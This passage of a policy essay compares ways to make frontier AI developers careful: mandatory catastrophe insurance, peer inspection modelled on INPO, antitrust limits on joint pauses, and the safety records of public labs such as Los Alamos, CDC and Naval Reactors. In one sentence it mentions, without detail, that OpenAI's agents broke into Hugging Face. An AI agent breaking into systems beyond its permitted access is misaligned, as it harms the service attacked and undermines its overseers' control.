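Compulsory insurance could make carelessness expensive every year, even if no inspector proved a violation. Suppose a developer must carry $10 billion of cover, and an insurer puts the annual chance of a disaster that uses up all of it at 2 per cent for a careless developer and 0.5 per cent for a careful one. Leaving out the insurer's own costs, the careless developer would pay $200 million a year in premiums and the careful one $50 million. The $150 million saving is 50 times the largest fine in Illinois. It would pay for a great deal of monitoring, but for less than five days of delay if a delay costs $1 billion a month.

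Insurance can also make a company more careless, because someone else pays for the damage. Trout argues that it reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent harm outweigh this effect. An insurer can monitor its customer, make it pay part of each loss, refuse to cover bad practices and fund safety research. But insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, and have encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information. Competition between insurers could therefore recreate the problem insurance was meant to solve.

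For that reason, Trout prefers a single specialized insurer for the few leading developers, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, and so have a reason to insist that they take care. Similarly, American reactor owners must all contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. Trout would limit the requirement to catastrophes, because customers and ordinary lawsuits already punish smaller failures. He would also bar a developer from meeting it through its own insurance company, since it would then be insuring itself.

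He doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless the law requires it, and he doesn't compare insurance in depth with licensing or direct inspection. Like other laws, the requirement would leave a gap if a strong rival stayed outside it. It also depends on courts or legislatures making developers liable for the harm, because otherwise an insurer has nothing to pay and little to charge for.

Pricing the insurance would be the hardest part. Car insurers learn from millions of accidents, but no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale Trout has in mind. An insurer would have to rely on near misses, audits and expert opinion. If it can't use these to tell a careful developer from a careless one, it will charge both the same premium, and neither will save money by being careful.

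## Can rivals agree to be careful together?

American nuclear utilities own a mutual insurer much like the one Trout proposes for AI developers, and they inspect one another's plants. They are the best-known case of an industry policing its own safety. If competing companies could do the same, AI developers would not have to wait for a law.

The nuclear utilities began cooperating on safety after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Until then, as Rees wrote in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), each had behaved like an "island unto itself". They learned from the accident that one badly run plant could turn the public against them all. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body whose directors are mostly utilities' chief executives.

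### Inspectors from other utilities

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), which investigated the 2010 spill, was interested in INPO because the oil industry might be able to copy it. *Changing Business as Usual* describes how a team of about 20 inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site and took up to two more to write and review their findings. They also watched operators handle simulated emergencies.

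INPO gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president took the chief executives of all 26 utilities into a private room and showed them every grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for everyone attending, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 and did not mention the others.

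The public never saw the grades, but the mutual insurer could, and it charged plants with good grades lower premiums. No utility ever left INPO, and one that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good supervision from somewhere else.

In *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010), industry leaders said INPO worked because chief executives took part and the criticism was harsh but private. The case that established INPO's reputation suggests they underrated the role of the regulator, the NRC. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and more letters, but the problems continued until the NRC closed the plant in 1987. When the company proposed a plan for reopening, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned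 it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal. They also had fewer emergency shutdowns. We can't tell how much of this INPO achieved, since every utility belonged to it and there was no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained experience. The Union of Concerned Scientists has complained that INPO did not inspect some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

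### Utilities with nothing to hide from each other

INPO began among companies with exclusive territories, so a utility in Illinois could teach one in Georgia how to stop a pump from failing without losing customers. This protection from rivals may have made the sharing possible.

However, INPO kept operating after utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that compete to sell power, and those reactors became safer. So the arrangement can survive the loss of protection from competition, at least when rivals sell something as uniform as electricity and none can win the whole market by being first. It is less clear whether competing companies could have started it themselves.

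Companies designing new kinds of reactor are a closer match for AI developers, because they compete to sell new technology and need investors. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, Gallier (2026) asked an INPO executive whether competition made these companies harder to work with. He replied that they understandably want to protect their designs, and that INPO was drawing up confidentiality agreements so that it could talk with them at all. INPO had hardly communicated with some of them.

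INPO's other support, the NRC's power to close plants, may be weakening. Participants in a February 2026 discussion thought that developments over the previous year had challenged the NRC's independence, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's summary, *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026). If the NRC becomes reluctant to close a plant, operators will have less reason to heed INPO's warnings.

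### Could the oil industry copy it?

The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 men and caused the largest oil spill in American waters. The commission found good reasons to think that oil companies could set up something like INPO. They were rich enough to pay for it, one company's disaster had harmed them all, and none could drill without the government's permission. Their engineers also knew more about drilling than government inspectors were ever likely to know.

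But the two industries differed in serious ways. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few well-known designs, while rigs move and drilling companies keep changing their technology. The oil industry also had many more companies, of very different sizes, and an inspector on loan from a rival might see something valuable. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* added that joint action by oil executives raises antitrust concerns that are less of a problem for regulated utilities.

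The commission was also wary of the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote the industry's safety standards and lobbied on its behalf. An industry representative told the commission that the standards had become the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could easily meet. The commission wanted a new safety body to be separate from the institute, but in 2011 the industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety within it.

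From 2004 to 2009, deaths per hour worked were more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, though many of the same companies worked in both. The commission took this as a sign that regulation and local safety culture matter, and that the danger isn't simply part of the business. The gap is also a reason to doubt that an industry body alone could have closed it.

### Responsible Care

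The American chemical industry tried to police itself without INPO's inspections or penalties. Its trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and years of falling public trust. Every member had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices. But the codes did not say how much pollution a company had to cut, and companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's directors described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that ignored the codes, but had never done so.

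King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996, giving more weight to more poisonous substances. They used each facility's size and products to estimate its expected emissions, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the estimate.

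The companies that joined Responsible Care polluted more than others of their size and type, and after 1990 they improved more slowly than those that stayed out. When King and Lenox compared each company or facility with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the program did harm, but found no sign that it helped its members improve. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those years.

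Responsible Care was meant to prevent accidents as well as reduce emissions. King and Lenox did not measure accidents because they are too rare, but their results still count against the Deepwater Horizon commission's more favourable account, which credited the programme's success to peer pressure among executives.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three ways such agreements fail. Bad companies may join to look respectable (adverse selection), members may relax once they have joined (moral hazard), and others may benefit from the industry's better reputation without doing the work (free riding). A good inspector can deal with the first two, but free riding is harder because the free rider may never join.

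The chemical industry responded to the research by saying it had since replaced the codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later concluded that self-regulation works best when members fear campaigners or new laws and when outsiders check on them, Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* reports. INPO had the NRC's backing and used inspectors from other companies, so it fits this description reasonably well.

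### What AI developers have agreed

The nearest thing to INPO in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit body whose members in 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Musk's xAI. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the forum runs a fund for independent safety research and a voluntary arrangement for sharing information. The forum has published few details of how the sharing works. It is useful for agreeing on principles and passing on warnings, but it has no inspectors, doesn't grade its members, and can't make any of them stop training a model.

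OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to peer inspection in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. But they tested only models that were already public, so neither could have caught a danger before release.

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development worldwide. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international system that could slow development. They wrote that no developer could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios reported that OpenAI had helped with the wording, and that Altman had discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials.

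In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei set out three steps. First, developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Next, they would coordinate the pace of progress with each other. Finally, governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first step. According to the news agency ANI, Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, and Musk posted "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

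On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Four days earlier the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue between the two governments on very advanced AI, with the next exchange planned by November. The channel could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country's companies may build.

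None of this had led to a joint pause by early December. Anthropic was delaying its next model alone, and outside evaluators had carried out a trial review at OpenAI. The easiest of Amodei's steps, which needs no agreement between rivals, had made the most progress.

### Which agreements would be illegal?

Rivals that agree to be careful together risk breaking American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers as illegal regardless of any benefit. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

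A pause limits output. Felstead examines four ways of arranging one, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023.

| Arrangement | What the developers do | Risk under American law |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | Each stops when it finds a danger, without promising its rivals anything | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to stop whenever any member's model fails a danger test | High, because a court may see an illegal limit on output |
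| Shared auditor | Each signs separately with the same auditor and promises to stop if its own or a rival's model fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
| Legal duty | All stop because the law requires it | None |

Good intentions are a poor defence in the most serious antitrust cases. If developers agreed on a minimum price for their safest models to fund more safety research, a court could still treat that as price fixing. They also couldn't agree that one would serve businesses and another consumers. Testing each other's models, reporting incidents to each other and building test models together carry much less legal risk, and Felstead thinks most such work would survive a challenge. The danger is that developers accidentally reveal a release date or a planned price while working together.

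Similarly, Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, and it specifically mentions those that limit production or technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those companies were withholding a benefit from the public, which is nearly the opposite of a safety pause, but the case shows that rivals can break the law without agreeing on prices.

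An agreement can still escape the European ban if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only the restrictions it needs and leaves real competition in place. A pause by every leading developer might not meet the last condition. Joint research is easier to justify because a general exemption covers it if the competitors' combined market share is no more than 25 per cent and they avoid forbidden terms, such as most limits on output. The largest AI developers together would probably exceed that share, so they would have to show that their agreement meets the four conditions.

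Felstead discusses two American laws that Congress could build on. Under one, from 1993, courts judge joint research by the rule of reason, and partners who notify the authorities avoid the usual tripling of damages. But the law excludes agreements that restrict the sale or distribution of a product, so it may not cover a pause. He suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

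The other law, from 2015, lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for AI, which would allow developers to exchange "information or assistance" to prevent, investigate or reduce the risks of frontier models. Felstead supports it. The exemption would remove most of the legal doubt about reporting incidents, but it may not cover a promise to stop training, which is not obviously information or assistance.

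Guidance from the authorities would be quicker than a new law but less secure. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Even if they issued new ones, customers and rivals could still sue.

An exemption that lets companies slow down together is risky because they might use it to save money or keep out a newcomer. That is a strong reason to require an official to approve each pause and to end it on a fixed date. Antitrust law may well discourage a joint pause, but it is a weak excuse for the developers' failure to test one another's unreleased models.

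### What would make an agreement last?

The earlier attempts suggest that it matters how many companies must agree, whether the others would notice a breach, what a company would lose by breaking the agreement, and whether one company's disaster would harm the rest.

| | Nuclear utilities | Offshore oil | Chemical companies | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | 26 utilities | Many operators and contractors | About 180 members in a much larger industry | Five leading American companies, and rivals in China |
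| Noticing a breach | Long inspections by people from other utilities | Difficult, because rigs move and methods differ | Companies assessed themselves | Easy for a release, hard for training |
| Penalty | Dearer insurance, or closure by the regulator | The government could refuse permission to drill | Expulsion, which the association had never used | None under the White House accord |
| Shared harm | Strong after Three Mile Island | Strong after the spill | Falling public trust in the whole industry | Weak so far |

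AI developers do well on the first. Five companies can reach an agreement more easily than 26, and four of them already meet in the Frontier Model Forum. But an agreement among American companies alone would have the same weakness as a national law if Chinese developers caught up.

Breaches are a bigger problem. Take the two companies that each earned $40 million if both were careful, and suppose these are yearly figures and no regulator will fine anyone. A company that secretly hurries earns $20 million a year more until its rival notices. Then the rival hurries too, and the cheat earns $10 million a year less than if both had stayed careful. If the rival takes a year to notice, cheating pays unless the two keep competing for more than two years afterwards. If it notices in a month, cheating loses money once they have competed for more than two months afterwards.

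So outside evaluators working in each company could do a great deal to sustain an agreement, if they are allowed to tell the other companies what they see. They would have to work much faster than INPO. At Anthropic's recent pace of one release every eight weeks, a company would release 13 models between two INPO inspections. And if one developer might soon build a system that gives it a permanent lead, quick detection may not help, because its rivals would be unable to punish it later.

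AI developers have not given each other or anyone else the power to impose penalties like those that INPO's members face. One developer might punish another for breaking an agreement by refusing to rent it computers, as SpaceX could with Anthropic, but if several rivals agreed to do this, they could face an antitrust suit. An American agreement would therefore need a regulator's backing, and would then begin to resemble a uniform binding rule.

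The developers' fates are also less closely tied than the utilities' were. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry hardly expanded for three decades. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's sales surged when it released GPT-6, and Anthropic completed a record share sale within four months. Customers and investors evidently did not think one developer's accident made the others' products too dangerous to buy. A worse accident might change that quickly. Utilities founded INPO only after a meltdown, and chemical companies started Responsible Care only after thousands died at Bhopal. AI developers would be unusual if they made a strong agreement before a disaster of their own.

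## Have government laboratories, which have no market rivals, been safer?

AI developers have not agreed to slow down together, and no law yet forces them to. A government could instead do the most dangerous AI research itself, in a laboratory with no customers to lose. The United States has used such laboratories for work on plutonium and deadly germs since the 1940s. If competition were the main reason hazardous work is unsafe, these laboratories should have excellent safety records.

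### Public money and private contractors

The Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them. The department repays each contractor's approved costs and adds a yearly fee that depends partly on performance. Los Alamos in New Mexico, which designed the first atomic bombs, is one of the 16. The University of California ran it from 1943 to 2006, when a for-profit company, Los Alamos National Security (LANS), took over. The university and the engineering firm Bechtel were among LANS's owners. Triad, a group of three non-profit institutions, replaced LANS in 2018.

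Suppose a contractor spends $2 billion of public money a year and can earn a $60 million fee, two-thirds of it for finishing projects on time. Hiring ten more safety analysts costs the contractor nothing directly, because the government reimburses their wages, though the money comes out of a fixed budget. But the contractor could lose millions in fees by halting a project until the analysts have checked it. The contractor also bears little of the cost of a nuclear accident, because the government covers most of the damage.

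Commercial reactors need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but the Department of Energy regulates most of its own nuclear sites. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. *Excellence Unfulfilled at the LANL's Plutonium Facility* (2013), by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, describes the board as an independent organization within the executive branch. The board can inspect sites, publish its findings and send recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, who must reply but may reject them. It doesn't issue licences and can't close a building.

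### Two analysts instead of seventeen

Los Alamos makes the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons in a building called PF-4. Too much plutonium in one place can cause a criticality accident, in which a chain reaction starts by itself and releases a burst of radiation that can kill people nearby. Water and plastic make such an accident more likely, so specialists have to work out in advance how much plutonium each workbench may hold and what might go wrong there.

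In 2005 federal officials found that Los Alamos relied too heavily on its specialists' experience and had not done all the written analyses the rules required. The next year LANS promised to write them. In 2007, after the safety board's staff raised concerns, LANS discovered that the amounts of nuclear material it allowed in the building's vaults could have started a chain reaction. In 2011 workers broke the safety limits while moving and photographing eight plutonium rods.

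Then the specialists began to leave. In July 2013 the safety board's chairman sent the Secretary of Energy a staff report on criticality safety at the laboratory (Winokur 2013). LANS had calculated that it needed 17 criticality analysts, but it had two full-time and two part-time, plus three part-time subcontractors. Of the 419 operations with plutonium and similar materials in PF-4, 110 had no proper analysis. Workers broke criticality rules 15 times in the first half of 2013, as often as in all of 2012, and outside inspectors noticed six of the 15 violations.

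The board's staff found one of them on a visit that May, when they noticed a container in part of a sealed cabinet where the rules allowed no such material. Workers evacuated the room. The next day several material handlers and production managers argued that nobody had broken a rule, because the cabinet held no liquid at the time. Senior managers overruled them, but their argument resembles the reasoning by which NASA's engineers came to accept damaged seals.

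The director of the Los Alamos laboratory stopped the work himself on 27 June 2013. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2013), the part of the Department of Energy that runs the weapons laboratories, called this a precaution. *DOE Report Outlines Criticality Safety Shortfalls* (Jacobson, 2014) reported that a year later the department still rated the criticality safety programme "inadequate" and the laboratory had only recently begun a slow restart. The Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* reported that some of the work took years more to restart.

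Los Alamos could stop its main work for three years because nobody else was able to take over and Congress kept funding it. No AI developer could expect to keep its customers through such a stoppage. This is the clearest benefit of insulation from rivals in the laboratory's record. But the same insulation had let the laboratory leave a known fault unfixed for eight years. Philadelphia Electric also ignored its inspectors until the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant, but the outside inspectors at Los Alamos could only ask for a report and a briefing.

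### A deadline and a bag of cat litter

In June 2011 a wildfire came within a few miles of thousands of drums of plutonium-contaminated waste that Los Alamos National Laboratory stored above ground. New Mexico's government wanted the drums removed, and in January 2012 the Department of Energy agreed to remove 3,706 cubic metres of waste by 30 June 2014. The waste would go to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository about 650 metres underground in a salt bed in the south-east of the state.

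Some drums contained nitrate salts, which make other materials burn fiercely. Workers had to mix the salts with something that soaks up liquid. The laboratory's instructions specified an organic absorbent, so the workers used cat litter made from wheat, which is a fuel, instead of clay litter, which would have been safe. One drum slowly heated up underground and burst on 14 February 2014.

Radioactive material escaped through an exhaust duct at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a Department of Energy waste repository. According to the department's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP)* (2015), 21 people tested positive for low levels of internal contamination, and instruments detected traces of plutonium and americium beyond the site. The investigators judged the above-ground release preventable. The repository took no new waste for about three years.

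The rush to remove the drums left less time for a chemist to read the instructions and object, but nobody can say how much the deadline contributed, since the writer might have put "organic" instead of "inorganic" even with plenty of time. The *Santa Fe New Mexican* reported in 2014 that the contractor was under pressure to meet the date and hoped to have its contract extended. A state government had set the deadline to protect people from fire, so even a target meant to improve safety can create production pressure.

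The government cut LANS's fee for that year by about 90 per cent, or $57 million, and later put the contract up for competition. New Mexico also took action against the Department of Energy, which settled for about $74 million in public works. Taxpayers paid for the settlement, so it seems unlikely to deter anyone.

### Los Alamos up to 2026

Safety problems continued after the restart. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against the laboratory's weapons work, collected headlines about two violations of nuclear safety standards in August 2017 and the suspension of workers that followed. Triad took over running the laboratory the next year. In 2021 PF-4 had four safety incidents within five months, including a torn glove that contaminated workers and too much nuclear material in one place. The government sent Triad a notice of violation in 2023 and withheld about $1.5 million of its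 fee.

The profit motive can't explain all this. The University of California closed the laboratory for months in 2004 over safety and security lapses, LANS stopped the plutonium work in 2013, and the 2021 incidents happened under a non-profit contractor. The list doesn't include rates for comparing the three contractors, but each had serious problems.

Pressure to produce has grown in the meantime. A federal law required the laboratory to make at least 10 weapon cores in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. It completed the first one for a new warhead in October 2024, and officials have since said they don't expect it to reach 30 a year until about 2028. Outside supervision has also weakened. In 2018 the Department of Energy tried to restrict the safety board's access to its sites, and Congress had to intervene. In 2025 only two of the board's five seats were filled, one too few for a quorum.

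Still, Los Alamos has had no fatal criticality accident since 1958. It has done well by the simplest measure of high reliability, the absence of catastrophe. But we can't tell whether this record resulted from good practice or luck, particularly in the years when the laboratory had two full-time analysts.

### Anthrax, influenza and smallpox

Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, work directly for the government, so no contractor's fee is at stake. In June 2014 one of its laboratories used acid to kill anthrax bacteria so that colleagues elsewhere in the agency could test a faster way of identifying them. A test plate showed no growth after 24 hours, and staff sent the samples to laboratories with weaker protection. A week later a scientist saw bacteria growing on the plate.

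CDC recommended antibiotics for 81 employees. None fell ill, and the bacteria in the samples were probably dead because they had been in acid for 24 hours, whereas the sample on the plate had been in acid for only ten minutes. In *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, the agency's director, Thomas Frieden, told Congress that the main cause was the lack of a written plan approved by senior staff. The scientists had also used a dangerous strain when a milder one would have worked. The same laboratory had sent live anthrax to two other laboratories in 2006, and Frieden admitted that CDC had corrected individual incidents over the years without dealing with the pattern.

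In another incident, in March 2014, a CDC laboratory accidentally mixed deadly H5N1 bird flu into a harmless strain and shipped it to the Department of Agriculture. Scientists there noticed in May and told the laboratory, but nobody told the CDC director until July, the week before he testified. CDC later blamed the lack of an approved procedure and staff who did not understand the reporting rules. Its investigators also found that the scientist had finished a task in 51 minutes that should take at least 90. So people in a public laboratory with no market rivals still hurry, for ordinary reasons such as a heavy workload.

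That July, staff of the Food and Drug Administration found forgotten vials of smallpox in a refrigerator at the National Institutes of Health. National Geographic (2016) reports that the vials had been there since the 1970s, although the virus was supposed to exist in only two places. People lost track of something that nobody had a reason to look for, as PG&E lost track of a worn hook, and no deadline or budget cut is needed to explain this.

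Frieden promised reforms and stopped his most secure laboratories from sending out biological material. Five months later, on 22 December 2014, a CDC technician may have come into contact with live Ebola virus, but did not become infected.

### Live spores in the post

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, used radiation to kill anthrax spores and sent them to laboratories developing detectors and treatments. In May 2015 a private company found live spores in a delivery. The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) states that Dugway then retested the 33 batches it still had of the 86 it had made since 2004, and 17 contained live spores. Dugway had sent 575 shipments of live spores to 194 laboratories and contractors, according to *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

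Dugway had tested every batch and declared it dead, but testing destroys the sample, so staff could test only part of each batch. If ten live spores remain in a batch and staff test a twentieth of it, they have about a 60 per cent chance of missing all ten. Scientists also knew little about how spores recover from radiation. The Army's investigators therefore could not say that better management would have prevented the shipments.

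The investigators did, however, find many problems with the management. Money was tight, staff cuts had left people with extra duties, and managers put too little into quality control. Complacency dated back to at least 2008. Leaders played down earlier mishaps or blamed others, and some staff manipulated the certificates that declared batches dead. Inspectors came every two or three years, announced their visits and never examined how Dugway made its product. Laboratories often scaled down dangerous work before inspections. One witness thought Army laboratories were withholding information from each other because they competed for funds, but the investigators found the evidence did not support this.

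A customer discovered the problem that inspectors had missed. If Dugway had faced competition, its customers might have switched suppliers after the first mishap, but it was the only Defense Department laboratory that produced and shipped such material on a large scale. By March 2018 the department reported that it had carried out 18 of the Army's 35 recommendations, but GAO found that the department had no way to tell whether they were working.

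### The Navy's reactors

Naval Reactors, another public organization, handles comparable dangers with a far better record. The Navy and the Department of Energy run it jointly, and it is responsible for the nuclear engines of American warships from design to disposal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares it with NASA and credits it with more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If each reactor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident every year, the chance of having no accidents in 5,500 reactor-years would be about 0.4 per cent. If the risk were 1 in 5,000, it would be about 33 per cent. The record therefore shows that accidents are rare but doesn't establish their exact rate.

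Naval Reactors differs from NASA most in who decides what is safe enough. Its technical requirements are controlled by engineers who aren't responsible for cost or schedule, and a manager who wants an exception has to persuade them. At NASA, the Shuttle programme controlled both the engineering and the safety work. NASA's safety offices got much of their money from the programmes they were meant to check, even though the Government Accountability Office had criticized this in 1990.

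People at Naval Reactors also stay long enough to see more of the results of their decisions. The director serves at least eight years and so is likely to be in charge when a shortcut causes trouble. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded the organization, led it for more than three decades. Staff write down the reason for each technical requirement, which keeps successors from dropping one because they don't know its purpose. At NASA, experienced engineers left their positions after a 1996 contract gave much of the Shuttle work to a private company, and less experienced engineers had to supervise that work.

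Naval Reactors expects disagreement, and if nobody presents a minority opinion, managers must look for the weaknesses themselves. By 2003 Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 people about the loss of Challenger, and NASA's senior managers attended the 143rd session. NASA had not used its past accidents to train new engineers in this way.

But these organizations have advantages besides independence. The investigators describe the Navy's related programme for keeping submarines watertight as "relatively immune to budget pressures", a protection the Shuttle lacked. The Navy started that programme only after the USS Thresher sank in 1963. The investigators chose these organizations for their success, so the comparison has the same weakness as the Berkeley group's sample.

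The Soviet navy is a useful check because it also had no commercial rivals or shareholders. It built nuclear submarines in a hurry to catch up with the Americans. A cooling failure on the K-19 in 1961 killed eight of the crew within weeks, and an explosion during refuelling killed ten men near Vladivostok in 1985. Public ownership was at least as complete as in the American case, and the technology was similar. The two programmes differed in their pace and in how much authority engineers had to resist pressure to hurry.

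### Are public laboratories worse, or just more open?

A list of accidents at public laboratories doesn't show that private ones are safer. Government bodies have to publish investigations that a company could keep to itself. Frieden told Congress that future reports of incidents might reflect a healthier culture rather than more danger. Public laboratories also take on hazardous work that no company wants. In 2000, Los Alamos researchers reviewed all 22 known criticality accidents in nuclear processing plants, and about 20 had happened at state-owned sites. The two at private companies, in Rhode Island in 1964 and at Tokaimura in Japan in 1999, killed three workers. But states had done nearly all of the processing, so the count is weak evidence of which kind of owner is safer.

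Laboratories that handle dangerous germs should allow a fairer comparison, since companies and universities run them too. The government's register of such laboratories had 230 entries in 2024, of which 13 per cent were federal, 17 per cent commercial and 5 per cent private, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. The Federal Select Agent Program (2022) counted 69 releases at registered laboratories in 2020. If federal laboratories also made up 13 per cent of the register that year and had an average record, they would have had about nine of these. However, the published totals don't divide releases by owner, and a real comparison would also need to account for how much work each laboratory did.

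Injury rates can be compared by owner. The DOE Office of Science's *Injury Rate Reduction Performance for Fiscal Year 2007* (2007) reports 1.23 recorded injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers at the office's laboratories. A quarter of large research companies had rates of 1.17 or less, so the public laboratories were almost in the top quarter. But the figure is old and mostly reflects ordinary accidents. Contractors also have a reason to record fewer injuries, because the Department of Energy uses these rates to decide which sites may join and stay in a voluntary safety programme (Department of Energy, *Understanding TRC and DART Rates*, 2024).

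Space launches are better evidence for independent checking than for public ownership, because private companies built the rockets for both Air Force and commercial launches. The Columbia investigators report that 2.9 per cent of the launches that the Aerospace Corporation checked for the Air Force failed, compared with 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector. The Aerospace Corporation is a non-profit body that the government pays to verify each rocket independently, without responsibility for cost or schedule. The commercial rate may rest on few launches, since seven failures in 48 would produce it.

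None of these figures proves that public laboratories are safer than private ones, or less safe.

### What public money leaves in place

A public laboratory has large advantages because it can survive a long pause and no investor can replace its managers for spending too much on safety. But Congress can still write a production target into law, a state can set a removal date, a contractor may want its fee, and the people who check the work can leave for better jobs. An agency may also hide a fault from the officials who control its budget, as a company might hide one from its customers. Naval Reactors kept these pressures away from technical decisions by giving the decisions to people with the power to refuse.

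### One public project for AI?

Several writers have proposed putting the most advanced AI research under public control. In 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth imagined an "island", a secure facility that alone could build the most powerful systems. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposed an international version the same year, in which governments would run one joint laboratory and ban everyone else from training models above a certain size. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028.

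The main argument for a single project is that it would end the race among domestic companies. The project would not need to release models to stay ahead of a domestic rival, and it could use any lead over foreign rivals to do more testing. Its models might also be harder to steal. A 2024 study by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND concluded that companies could not yet protect their models from the most capable foreign intelligence services and would need government help to do so. Aschenbrenner relies heavily on the danger of such theft. He makes a strong case about theft by outsiders, but secrecy does not always stop insiders. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at wartime Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the atomic bomb.

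Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson reach a different conclusion in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They accept that merging the projects would reduce racing within the West, but they worry that it would concentrate too much power and could intensify the race with China. Several developers can expose or restrain one another, whereas a single project might give a small group of officials control of systems that nobody else can match. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suggested in 2023 that a network of public laboratories in several countries could avoid this concentration of power, since no single government would control them all. Such a network would reduce the concentration but bring back some of the difficulty of agreeing on a pace.

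A race between states could be more dangerous than one between companies. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a national crash programme would alarm rival governments, which might sabotage it or start their own. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, merging five teams into two lowers the risk of disaster from 67 to 42 per cent when enmity is 0.5 and all capabilities are known. But if the two remaining teams are hostile states that consider losing as bad as a disaster, enmity rises to 1 and the risk returns to 67 per cent, unless the merger also gives one side a much larger lead.

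States may also keep hurrying after the reason to hurry has disappeared. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb. By late 1944 it was fairly clear that Germany would not build one, yet only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason. The others had a new technology nearly finished and a war to end. The Army used the bomb three weeks after the first test.

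Decisions made at the start, more than ownership, would determine whether a public AI project resembled Los Alamos or Naval Reactors. To resemble Naval Reactors, it would need safety engineers with their own budget and the authority to refuse a training run, a director with a long term, and inspectors who could close it. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a government that builds AI out of fear of another country's AI would be asking its own inspectors to stop a project it considers vital to national security, and much of the evidence would be secret. Naval Reactors also had decades to refine one kind of machine, while an AI project would have to judge machines that change every few months, and far fewer people outside it would understand them well enough to object.
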